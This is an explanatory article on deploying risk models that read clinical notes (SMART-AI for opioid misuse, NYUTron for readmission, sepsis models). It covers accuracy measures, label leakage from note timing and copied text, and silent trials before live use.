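# Bringing risk models that read clinical notes into bedside decision support

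## What is a text-based risk model, and what does decision support ask of it?

A text-based risk model is a program that reads clinicians' notes about a patient and estimates the probability that the patient has an undiagnosed condition, such as opioid use disorder, or will have an event, such as sepsis or a return to hospital within a month. The notes are stored in the electronic health record, the hospital's software for patient data, along with fields for laboratory values, prescriptions and billing codes. Most older risk scores use only those fields.

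Decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the point of a decision, often as an alert when the clinician opens a chart. A risk model can supply that information, but the overwhelming majority of medical prediction algorithms are never put to this use. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this gap by its common name, the "last-mile problem", in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*.

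### What notes hold that codes lack

Coded fields record what somebody had a reason to code, such as a diagnosis that supports a bill. Notes also hold suspicion, social circumstances and behaviour. Here is an invented note for a man with an infected arm:

> 54M, L forearm cellulitis, brought in by sister. Says he takes "a couple extra" oxycodone when his back is bad. Sister says the bottle is empty by week two. Sleeping in his car since March. Irritable when asked about last refill. Sweaty, yawning, ?early withdrawal. Recheck tonight.

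The coded record of this admission would probably show cellulitis, back pain and an oxycodone prescription. It has no field for the sister's remark or for the question mark before "early withdrawal". There is a code for homelessness, but clinicians seldom enter codes of that kind. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, a study of US notes, text models identified 93.8% of patients with adverse social circumstances, while diagnostic codes captured 2.0%. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports a similar gap, 95.8% against 2.8%, but its categories include marital status and occupation, which few people would expect a doctor to code.

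Codes do better for opioids but still miss many cases. Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, cite a validation study in which codes caught 56% of expert-confirmed misuse cases in the emergency department, and only 31% among patients who were then admitted to the hospital. Workman, Kupersmith and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Veterans with Problematic Opioid Use*, searched the notes of 222,371 US veterans. They found 57,331 patients whose notes pointed to problematic opioid use but who had no code for it, compared with 6,997 patients who had the code. The larger figure is very likely too high, because one positive passage was enough to count a patient, suspected use counted as positive, and the software could make errors in any of 8.8 million passages. But even half that number would be about four times the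 size of the coded group. Workman and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be reluctant to record the diagnosis.

### SMART-AI, step by step

SMART-AI is a neural network that the University of Wisconsin's hospital uses to screen inpatients for risk of opioid use disorder. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues trained it at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago to detect misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs (*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, 2022).

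The program uses every note, of any type, that staff file in the first 24 hours after a patient arrives. An open-source language tool, cTAKES, finds the medical terms and replaces each with a code from the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue of medical concepts that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. The code depends on phrasing, so "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" receive different codes in an example from *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023). The Wisconsin team left the tool's negation module off, so a phrase like "denies heroin use" can still produce a code for heroin.

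The sequence of concepts then goes into a convolutional neural network. The network turns each concept into a vector of numbers and slides small filters along the sequence, each of which responds to particular runs of neighbouring concepts. It then uses these responses to compute a separate probability for each type of misuse. The network has a vocabulary of 37,317 concepts and about 12.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small compared with current language models. Because it works from concepts, the developers could publish the trained model without publishing any patient's words. However, the network receives nothing from text that cTAKES fails to recognise as a medical term, so a sentence such as "The bottle is empty by week two" would probably add little to its input.

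Training the network to recognise patterns associated with misuse required patients whose status was known. At Rush, staff screened inpatients with one question about alcohol and one about drugs. Those who screened positive went on to longer questionnaires, the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT) and the Drug Abuse Screening Test (DAST). Afshar and colleagues counted an AUDIT score of at least 5 for women or 8 for men as alcohol misuse, and a DAST score above 2 as drug misuse. Their development data covered 54,915 hospitalised adults and 664,836 notes, and 3.5% of the patients had some form of misuse. Staff entered the questionnaire scores outside the notes, so the network could not copy them from the text. The scores depend on what patients were willing to admit, and they measure risky behaviour, which is a broader category than diagnosed use disorder.

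*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) includes a de-identified triage note that illustrates what the model can catch. A man came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and a recent kidney diagnosis. His list of past problems included a heroin overdose, between a broken finger and a knee complaint. The model returned a probability of 0.6753, and the tool flags patients above a threshold of 0.05.

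### What the accuracy figures mean

Afshar and colleagues tested the model on 16,917 Rush hospitalisations from the year after the training period. Their published rates for opioid misuse at the 0.05 threshold work out roughly like this for 1,000 patients:

| | Opioid misuse | No opioid misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 971 | 974 |
| Total | 23 | 977 | 1,000 |

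Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the event that the model flags (20 of 23, or 87%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event that it does not flag (971 of 977, or 99%). Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the event (20 of 26, or about three in four). Of the three, positive predictive value most directly affects the clinician who receives the alert, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 5 patients in 1,000 misused opioids, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about four correct flags and six false ones.

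All three measures change with the threshold, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the event is rare, a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts. In the same test, SMART-AI had an AUC of 0.96 for misuse of drugs other than opioids, but only 39% of the patients it flagged had that kind of misuse.

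The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size. Halving every probability leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 10% risk now appears to have a 5% risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients who get a score of 5%, about one in twenty should have the event. A tool that alerts at a fixed probability needs good calibration, since a shift in the scores changes which patients it flags. Afshar and colleagues had to recalibrate SMART-AI for its test year, when misuse was more common among the screened patients than in training. *CURA* (2026), a paper on calibrating clinical language models, notes that the vast majority of studies in its field optimise and report ranking and give calibration little attention.

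### Two other designs

Many newer systems use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and train it on raw notes. NYUTron, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues built at NYU Langone Health in New York, has 109 million parameters. The team first pretrained the network by hiding random words in 7.25 million notes and training it to fill them in, which requires no labels. They then fine-tuned it for each task on notes with known outcomes, such as whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUC of around 0.75 for readmission, compared with 100,000 for the same kind of network without pretraining.

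The other design involves no local training. Someone gives a general large language model the notes and a written instruction, called the prompt, and the model returns either a yes or no or a probability. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the prompt contains no solved examples. This design is by far the easiest for a hospital to try.

Vitale, Della Morte and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records*, found that zero-shot language models performed badly at identifying patients eligible for a hospital's cardiovascular risk programme. They used the consultation reports of 3,482 patients at a geriatric clinic in Utrecht. Four zero-shot models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, of 33 to 35%. A transformer they designed for long records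 scored roughly 90 to 92%.

Much of that gap probably comes from how the comparison was set up. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it answered yes for about 86% of patients, when only 19% were eligible. But the prompt asked whether the patient had an elevated risk of cardiovascular disease, and yes is often a defensible answer for patients whose average age is 74. The label recorded only whether a nurse had assigned the visit one of four appointment codes. A model trained on those labels can learn the clinic's coding habits, but a prompted model has no access to them. The language models were also old, because the hospital's secure cloud did not yet offer newer releases. A simple linear classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 of 86%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the best transformer run.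 The study therefore provides good evidence for training on local labels, but only weak evidence that the elaborate architecture is worth using.

Newer general models do better, at least at predicting death. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used first-day notes from a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. Zero-shot DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reached AUCs of 0.908 and 0.898 for death in hospital, compared with 0.880 for the best fine-tuned clinical transformer. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports that a zero-shot prompt performed about as well as classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 labelled records per cancer type.

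Prompting may work better for predicting death than for other outcomes, though. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, compared models on five tasks at NYU, including readmission, length of stay and insurance denial. Their own one-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning, had a mean AUC of 0.852, against 0.725 for zero-shot DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 came close only on mortality, with 0.942 against 0.959. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the published medical text used to train general models covers the signs of approaching death well, but not operational outcomes. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Zhu and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.876 for readmission from a prompted model, far higher than any model in the NYU study achieved on that task without fine-tuning. For now, a hospital that has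 few labels and wants to predict mortality has good reason to try prompting. A hospital that wants to predict readmission or length of stay should test prompting against a model trained on its own records.

Calibration varies among prompted models. In Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, a prompted open model had an AUC of 0.70, and its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. Tuning it on outcomes from past notes raised the AUC to 0.80 and reduced the calibration error to 4.0 points. GPT-5 performed about as well as the tuned model without tuning. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, GPT models ranked patients about as well as a conventional model but had limitations in calibration.

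### From a probability to a decision

A prediction can support a decision only if it reaches someone while there is still time to act and there is something worth doing. A window longer than SMART-AI's 24 hours would supply more notes, but the average US hospital stay lasts 4.6 days and an addiction specialist has to see the patient before discharge. Wisconsin already had an addiction consultation service for the alert to recommend, and the developers judged that the service could handle 26 alerts per 1,000 patients. The same kind of score is less useful for cocaine or methamphetamine because treatments are less established, and Afshar and colleagues point out that a hospital can switch that output off. NYUTron's readmission score arrives when the doctor signs the discharge note, in time to arrange follow-up but too late to change most of the hospital care.

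Acting on a false flag can also do harm. Zitu and colleagues cite a study with simulated patients in which 40.7% of primary care clinics would not take on a new patient already receiving long-term opioids, so a mistaken label could leave someone without a doctor. For this reason, SMART-AI's developers want a confirmatory screen after a flag. Even a sensible planned response may not change care. At Wisconsin, the rate of addiction consultations stayed about the same after launch.

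Turning a trained model into a dependable tool takes several stages. Developers first test it retrospectively, on records that already existed when they built it, and ideally include a temporal test, on records later than those used for training. External validation tests the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients, but the people treating them do not see its output. Clinicians then choose the alert threshold and decide who should receive alerts and how they should respond. Engineers connect the model to the record system, and hospital committees, sometimes with a regulator, decide whether to approve it. After launch, a trial can measure the tool's effect on care. Monitoring continues as long as the tool is in use, to catch drift, a change over time in patients, notes or practice that alters the model's accuracy.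 Zitu and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of opioid harms in clinical text and found that most were retrospective.

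## Why does a good score on past notes overstate what the model can do?

A retrospective test uses finished records, in which staff have already signed and corrected the notes and coded the stay. Much of that work happens after a live tool would have to produce its score. Leakage is information in the test data that would not exist when a real prediction is made.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much leakage can inflate a model's score. Using a public database of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, they predicted death in hospital from only the billing codes of the same stay and reached AUCs of about 0.97. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so no bedside tool could use them. The database's documentation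 warns against using a stay's codes to predict events within that stay, but 37 of 92 published models that made such predictions with the database or its predecessor did so.

### How notes give the answer away

A developer can leave out billing codes, but notes are harder to clean because the leaking information sits in ordinary sentences and the time on a note is often misleading. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 but dates it 8:20, the estimated time of the visit. A test that sorts entries by their stated time would give the model this observation almost two hours before the nurse entered it.

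Doctors' notes can be delayed even longer. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* (Payne, Alonso and colleagues, 2018) measured, at two University of Washington hospitals, the time between a doctor's visit to the patient and the moment when colleagues could open the note. For doctors who typed as usual, the median was 190 minutes and the longest was 19 hours. In a later sample from the same hospitals, doctors signed 29% of progress notes after 4 pm, and only the author could see a note before it was signed (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021, *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*).

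These delays can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* covers emergency visits at two large US health systems in 2010 and 2011. Only 51% of visits at one system and 35% at the other had a complete set of notes on the day the patient arrived. One detector's score for telling influenza from other illness rose from 0.74 on the day of arrival to 0.92 the next day, as more notes came in. A retrospective test on the complete notes would give a figure close to the higher one, even for a tool that had to run on the first day. Doctors may well file notes faster now, but a developer would have to check.

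Late additions to notes cause a related problem, because most record systems do not keep a full history of edits. Suppose a doctor writes a note on Monday and adds a test result on Wednesday. The research copy may hold the Wednesday text under the Monday time, in which case the input for a Tuesday prediction includes a result that was not yet in the note. If the copy has the Wednesday time instead, a filter that removes notes dated after the prediction will also discard Monday's text, which a live tool would have had.

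Copied text is very common in clinical notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that over half the text in more than 100 million notes was duplicated. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copied share of trainee doctors' notes in an intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer found at least one copy-related error in 86% of the notes checked. Most of the errors were omissions, but 11% were statements that had been true earlier and no longer were. In a typical case given by Payne and colleagues, the plan reads "will obtain MRI" on the day after the scan.

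Stale text copied from earlier notes is more likely to worsen a model's predictions than to improve them. Copying also inflates the test score when developers split the data by note instead of by patient. The same paragraph can then appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising a patient it has already seen. Keeping all of a patient's notes in the same set prevents this.

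Clinicians also write down a diagnosis before anyone codes it. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to predict type 2 diabetes from notes written before the diagnosis. The first diabetes code and the first explicit mention in the notes had different dates for 25% of diabetic patients in one hospital's data and 44% in another's. Where the mention came first, a model trained on everything before the code would have been given notes that already named the disease it was meant to predict. The team used a language model to find the earliest mention and removed the notes from that point on. A manual check of 150 remaining notes found one that should have been removed.

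The way developers select notes can give away the outcome even when no single sentence does. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case in which developers use notes up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, and notes up to discharge for everyone else. The model can then learn that text about coming off a ventilator, or just a long record, means no sepsis.

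### Masking the discharge plan

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, tried to find and remove leaking text. They built models to predict whether a patient would go home the day after elective spine surgery. They trained the models on 1,251 patients, validated them on 313 and tested them on 392, all from one academic hospital. About 22% of the held-out patients went home the next day.

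The team first filtered the notes by date, then trained a clinical transformer on the remaining text without altering any words, so that it could pick up shortcuts. To identify these shortcuts, they computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each word pushes a prediction up or down. Words about discharge repeatedly ranked among the top contributors, although every note had passed the date filter.

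Cho and colleagues replaced a word with a blank marker if its SHAP value was in the top 1% and it was also on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up in advance. They then retrained the transformer. Because a word has to be on the list, the method can only remove words that somebody already suspected, and they acknowledge that it may miss subtler clues.

| Model | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Brier score |
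|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, before masking | 0.88 | 61% | 68% | 0.09 |
| Notes, after masking | 0.85 | 66% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Coded data only | 0.95 | 69% | 62% | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration. Here the Brier score improved although the ranking got slightly worse, which suggests that the masked model's probabilities were closer to the truth. The loss of 0.03 in AUC is small and could be partly due to chance, since the validation and test sets contained only 70 and 88 next-day discharges. The last row weakens the case for using notes for this task, because the coded surgical data did better without them.

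Cho and colleagues also masked the notes in models that combined word frequencies with the coded data, and the effect there looks far larger. Before the SHAP-based masking, the best of these models had an AUC of 0.92 and caught 82% of next-day discharges at a threshold of 0.5. Afterwards, its AUC was 0.91 and its Brier score had fallen from 0.09 to 0.02, but it flagged nobody at that threshold.

The fall in Brier score is not good evidence of better calibration, because Brier scores are naturally lower when the event is rarer. A model that flags nobody is right about every patient who stays, so its accuracy equals the share who stay. The published figure is 96%, which implies that about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% before masking. The AUC of the logistic regression model also rose from 0.78 to 0.93 after masking, which removing words should not cause. The two sets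 of results probably come from different mixes of patients. The practical warning still holds that a model can rank patients well even if its predictions never cross a fixed threshold.

Even the masked models may have seen notes that revealed the outcome. For patients who stayed longer, the team kept all notes up to two days before discharge. A patient who went home on the fifth day after surgery could therefore contribute a note from the third day, which already rules out discharge the day after surgery. Masking the word "discharge" leaves phrases such as "postoperative day 3" in the notes. A fair test would have used the same cutoff, in hours after surgery, for every patient.

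It is also unclear whether the masked words were leakage at all. Suppose the surgeon writes "home tomorrow" on the evening of the operation and signs the note at once. A live tool could read those words, so they are not leakage by the definition above. But the surgeon has already decided, and would learn nothing from a prediction based on them. A bed manager who has not read the note might find that prediction very useful. Whether to mask such text depends on who will receive the prediction.

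### When the model repeats a suspicion

The same difficulty applies to diagnosis. Chaturvedi and colleagues' filter keeps notes in which a doctor has ordered a blood test for diabetes, because nobody has made the diagnosis yet. But the order shows that the doctor was already considering diabetes.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a model can learn from clinicians' behaviour alone, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The model received basic facts about the patient and the admission, along with itemised charges from the first calendar day, which showed the tests, drugs and services staff had used. It had no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared the model with published ones that used the full record, including notes.

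| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe models like this as looking over the clinician's shoulder. A doctor who orders a troponin test suspects a heart attack, so the order predicts trouble whatever the result. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may relax while the model still reports a high risk. They also cite an earlier finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived longer, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but came from a test at an unusual hour, which someone had been worried enough to order.

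The comparison does not prove that full-record models work this way, because the two sets of models came from different hospitals and some charges reflect the patient's condition quite directly. A ventilator charge, for example, is about as informative as a low oxygen reading. But the study does provide a benchmark. If a model scores no higher than one built on charges, its score does not show that it adds anything to what the staff already knew. The concern is probably greater for models that read notes, because a note mixes observations ("sweaty, yawning") with the writer's interpretation of them ("?early withdrawal").

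Sepsis is the clearest test case, because the record shows when staff began to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used model from the record-system vendor Epic that works from coded data. The study took the model's highest score from each of 77,582 hospital stays, then repeated this with earlier and earlier time limits. The AUC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, with only those from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

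Some of that drop has causes other than copying clinicians. Early prediction is harder, and a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The last test also put the models at a disadvantage, because it counted a septic patient's scores only up to the first order but could use the highest score from the entire stay of a patient who never had such an order. But Epic's model, which used antibiotic orders as an input, fell more than the comparison model.

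Results from a newer version of the sepsis model suggest that developers can largely avoid the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

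#### Is a repeated suspicion worth having?

An alert about something already in the notes can still be useful if nobody has acted on it. A hospital stay produces more text than most people will read, and the person who writes down a worry is often not the person who could act on it. For example, someone had already recorded the heroin overdose that SMART-AI picked up. Showing such a line to the treating doctor may help even if the model has no medical insight. The uncoded cases among US veterans suggest that such lines are common. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see a use for these models in planning staff and beds.

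The argument is much weaker when nobody suspected anything. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes an "awareness deadlock" in which the doctor orders no test, the model treats the missing result as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures the doctor. It cites a published sepsis model that replaced missing values with −9,999, so an unordered lactate test could look like an impossibly healthy result. A text model could fail the same way if it treats a note that never mentions drugs as evidence that the patient does not use them.

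Prasad and colleagues built alternative models that need no diagnostic tests. A model using age, sex and the first vital signs reached an AUC of 0.77 for sepsis in held-out patients. Adding a yes-or-no entry for major existing illness and three short questions for staff raised the AUC to 0.83. These AUCs are lower than many in the literature, but the models' predictions are available before anyone suspects sepsis.

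To check whether a model adds to what staff already know, developers can split the test patients by whether staff had already acted. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* does this by separately analyzing septic patients for whom nobody had ordered a sepsis screen or blood culture within 30 minutes of triage. Sensitivity in that group is a better guide to the tool's likely value than the overall AUC. The check is easiest before launch, because later records will include clinicians' responses to alerts.

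### Events that nobody recorded

Testing a model also requires knowing which patients had the event, and an event counts only if somebody recorded it. An assault on a nurse may never reach an incident report. A readmission to another hospital does not appear in the first hospital's record. Billing codes, as the previous section described, miss many cases of opioid misuse. They can also overstate illness. According to the guide to data preparation, some codes reflect a diagnosis doctors were only considering, or a bill that makes the illness look worse than it was.

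Missing cases distort the accuracy figures in ways that are hard to guess. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients misuse opioids and codes identify 20 of them. A model flags 36 patients, of whom 18 are coded cases, 12 are uncoded cases and 6 do not misuse opioids.

| | Measured against codes | Measured against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 36 (50%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |

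In this invented case, the codes overstate how well the model finds patients, because patients with an obvious problem are more likely to get a code and are also easier to spot in the notes. The codes also make the model's alerts look less trustworthy than they are. A developer who sees only the first column cannot tell how large either error is.

For some conditions, laboratory results provide an independent check on diagnosis codes. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares the two for seven conditions, including acute kidney injury and low blood sodium. Opioid use disorder and violence have no such test, so researchers need interviews or careful chart review for at least a sample of patients. That sample must include patients whom neither the model nor the staff flagged.

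A clinical definition of a disease can also depend on whether clinicians suspected it. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Their results, though encouraging, therefore cannot show whether the model finds cases that clinicians miss completely.

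The recorded time of an event may also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by the standard definition. If a model predicted this onset four hours ahead, its alert would still come about three hours after these clinicians wanted to treat.

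### One patient's timeline

The man with the infected arm from the previous section can show what a fair test looks like. Say he arrives at 14:00 on Monday, and the tool must give its score at 14:00 on Tuesday. To avoid relying on codes, the researchers interview every patient on the ward later in the week to establish who has opioid use disorder. His record eventually contains these entries:

| Entry | Time it bears | Time filed | May the test use it? |
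|---|---|---|---|
| Triage note: sister says the oxycodone runs out early | Mon 14:10 | Mon 14:20 | Yes |
| Emergency doctor's note: "?early withdrawal" | Mon 16:00 | Mon 18:40 | Yes |
| Admission note, with a paragraph added later about pills bought on the street | Mon 19:00 | Mon 20:10, edited Wed 10:00 | Monday's text only |
| Nurse's observation: sweating, restless | Tue 08:00 | Tue 11:30 | Yes |
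| Ward doctor's note: "likely opioid use disorder, call addiction team" | Tue 09:40 | Tue 16:20 | No |
| Addiction specialist's note | Wed 11:00 | Wed 12:15 | No |
| Billing code for opioid dependence | Mon, as the admission date | The following week | No |

Filtering entries by the time shown on them would let in the ward doctor's note, the billing code and Wednesday's paragraph about street pills, each of which nearly gives away the answer. If the hospital has kept only the latest version of the admission note, it is safest to drop the note, although the test then lacks text that the live tool would have had. The cut-off has to be 24 hours after arrival for every patient, whether or not they have the disorder and however long they stay.

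The emergency doctor's "?early withdrawal" stays in the model's input because it was on file in time. Nobody had called the addiction team by 14:00 on Tuesday, so this man is one of the patients whose care an alert might have changed. The researchers should report the model's sensitivity for those patients separately.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time before choosing any inputs, and using the time when the record system stored each item. The guide to data preparation recommends testing the software by processing a whole stay at once, processing it again in steps as the data would have arrived, and confirming that the results match. Neither precaution helps if the database never stored the real filing times. Running the model on live notes avoids that problem. When NYUTron's developers did this, its AUC fell.

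## How is a model tested on live notes before anyone acts on it?

A silent trial, also called a shadow-mode test, runs a finished model on current patients and hides its output from the staff treating them. The model can read only what the record system has delivered by the time it makes a prediction, so nobody has to filter out late entries, such as the ward doctor's note on the man with the infected arm.

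Hiding the output also keeps interventions from distorting the measured accuracy. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent the event it predicted, the patient counts as a false alarm, so more effective alerts make the model look less accurate. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, warn that a model's performance becomes hard to assess once its predictions prompt an intervention. A silent trial may be the last chance to measure accuracy without this distortion.

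### Setting up the run

The developers should first freeze the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of drug treatment for an irregular heartbeat, recommends a silent run with a "locked" model before any prediction influences care. The developers should also fix the threshold, the time of prediction and the definition of the outcome before the run. If they pick the threshold after seeing the live results, they can't use the same results to test it.

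Somebody also has to collect the outcomes without telling the clinicians what the model predicted. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Clinicians treated infants with swollen kidneys as usual, while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and later looked up which children had needed surgery.

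The Toronto model reads ultrasound images, not text, but its silent trial revealed a failure that testing on the original dataset had missed. The AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.50 on the new patients. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and had more right-sided disease, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

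Kwong and colleagues had used patients from the first silent trial to repair the model, so those patients could no longer provide an independent test. The team added them to the training data and ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which the model's AUC was about 0.91. A hospital planning a silent trial should probably allow time for a second one.

Text feeds can break in similar ways. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists problems that a silent run can reveal, including inputs that fail to arrive, changes in which data are missing, and delays or alert volumes that make the tool impractical. If the feed of emergency department notes stopped, the model would not receive the sister's remark about the oxycodone or the doctor's "?early withdrawal". It would still return a score, probably a lower one, and might give no error message.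 A new nursing template or an unfamiliar type of note could also shift the scores without anyone noticing.

To find the cause of poor accuracy on live notes, the team can save each score with the exact text the model received, then later run the archived notes for the same patients through the model. If the two scores differ, the likely cause is the feed or the timing of the notes. If they agree but accuracy is still poor, the patient population or the way staff write notes has probably changed.

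The run should last long enough for the team to observe the number of events it needs. The team also has to wait for the outcomes, so a run testing a model that predicts 30-day readmission cannot end until 30 days after the last discharge.

### NYUTron at the moment of discharge

NYUTron, the NYU Langone transformer, is one of the few text-based models with published results from a large live run. Its developers pretrained it on 4.1 billion words of notes from 387,144 patients at four hospitals between 2011 and 2020. For the readmission task, they assembled 506,740 discharge notes from 413,845 patients. They counted a readmission only if the record contained a new NYU admission note within 30 days of discharge.

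The live run lasted from January to April 2022. Each time a doctor signed a discharge note, the record system sent the text to a server, which calculated the probability of readmission and stored it. The developers had already set the threshold at 0.07, which caught at least 80% of readmissions in their validation data.

| Test | Period of the notes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | January 2011 to May 2021 | 0.841 |
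| Later records | June to December 2021 | 0.802 |
| Live run | January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

Most of the drop appeared before the model went live. The random split may have been too easy, because the developers seem to have divided the data by note instead of by patient. The further drop of 0.015 in the live run is small, probably because NYUTron reads a single note as soon as the doctor signs it, so the live text is almost the same as the archived text. A model like SMART-AI, which reads everything filed in the first 24 hours, depends much more on when notes arrive. NYUTron's result is therefore weak evidence that such a model's performance would drop as little in live use.

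Unlike the development notes, the live notes contained leftover web formatting, which the software had to strip out. They were also longer, averaging about 1,180 words compared with 960. NYUTron cuts off each note at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it read less than half of an average live note. The extra length might account for part of the remaining drop.

Of the 29,286 discharges in the live run, 3,271 (11.2%) led to a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, a sensitivity of 82.3%. Its positive predictive value was 20.6%, so it flagged about 13,000 discharges in all, or 45% of the total.

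These figures are much less favorable than those from an earlier comparison with doctors. The developers had given 20 discharge notes to six physicians and asked which patients would return. NYUTron caught 9 of the 11 who did, while the median physician caught half, and each wrongly flagged one of the nine who did not. In the live run, at the same threshold, NYUTron wrongly flagged about 40% of the patients who did not return. Twenty notes are far too few to show that the model beats doctors, and five of the six physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees.

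#### Were the readmissions preventable?

After the live run, a panel of physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They judged 61 unplanned and 27 preventable. Three of the preventable cases involved *Clostridioides difficile*, a contagious bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital.

The 27% is not a reliable estimate for all 2,692 correct predictions, because the developers took 20 cases from each of five large departments, half with the highest scores in that department and half with the lowest. The reviewers also knew that each patient had come back, which makes an oversight easier to spot.

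The model's average predicted probability was 82% for planned readmissions but only 32% for unplanned ones, perhaps because the discharge notes for planned readmissions mentioned the next procedure or round of treatment. Predicting planned readmissions raises the model's measured accuracy but doesn't help doctors prevent readmissions, because the hospital has already arranged for these patients to return.

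#### Use since the trial

The developers call the live run non-interventional, but the software they describe emailed each result to the doctor who had signed the note. If it sent those emails during the trial, the trial was not strictly silent.

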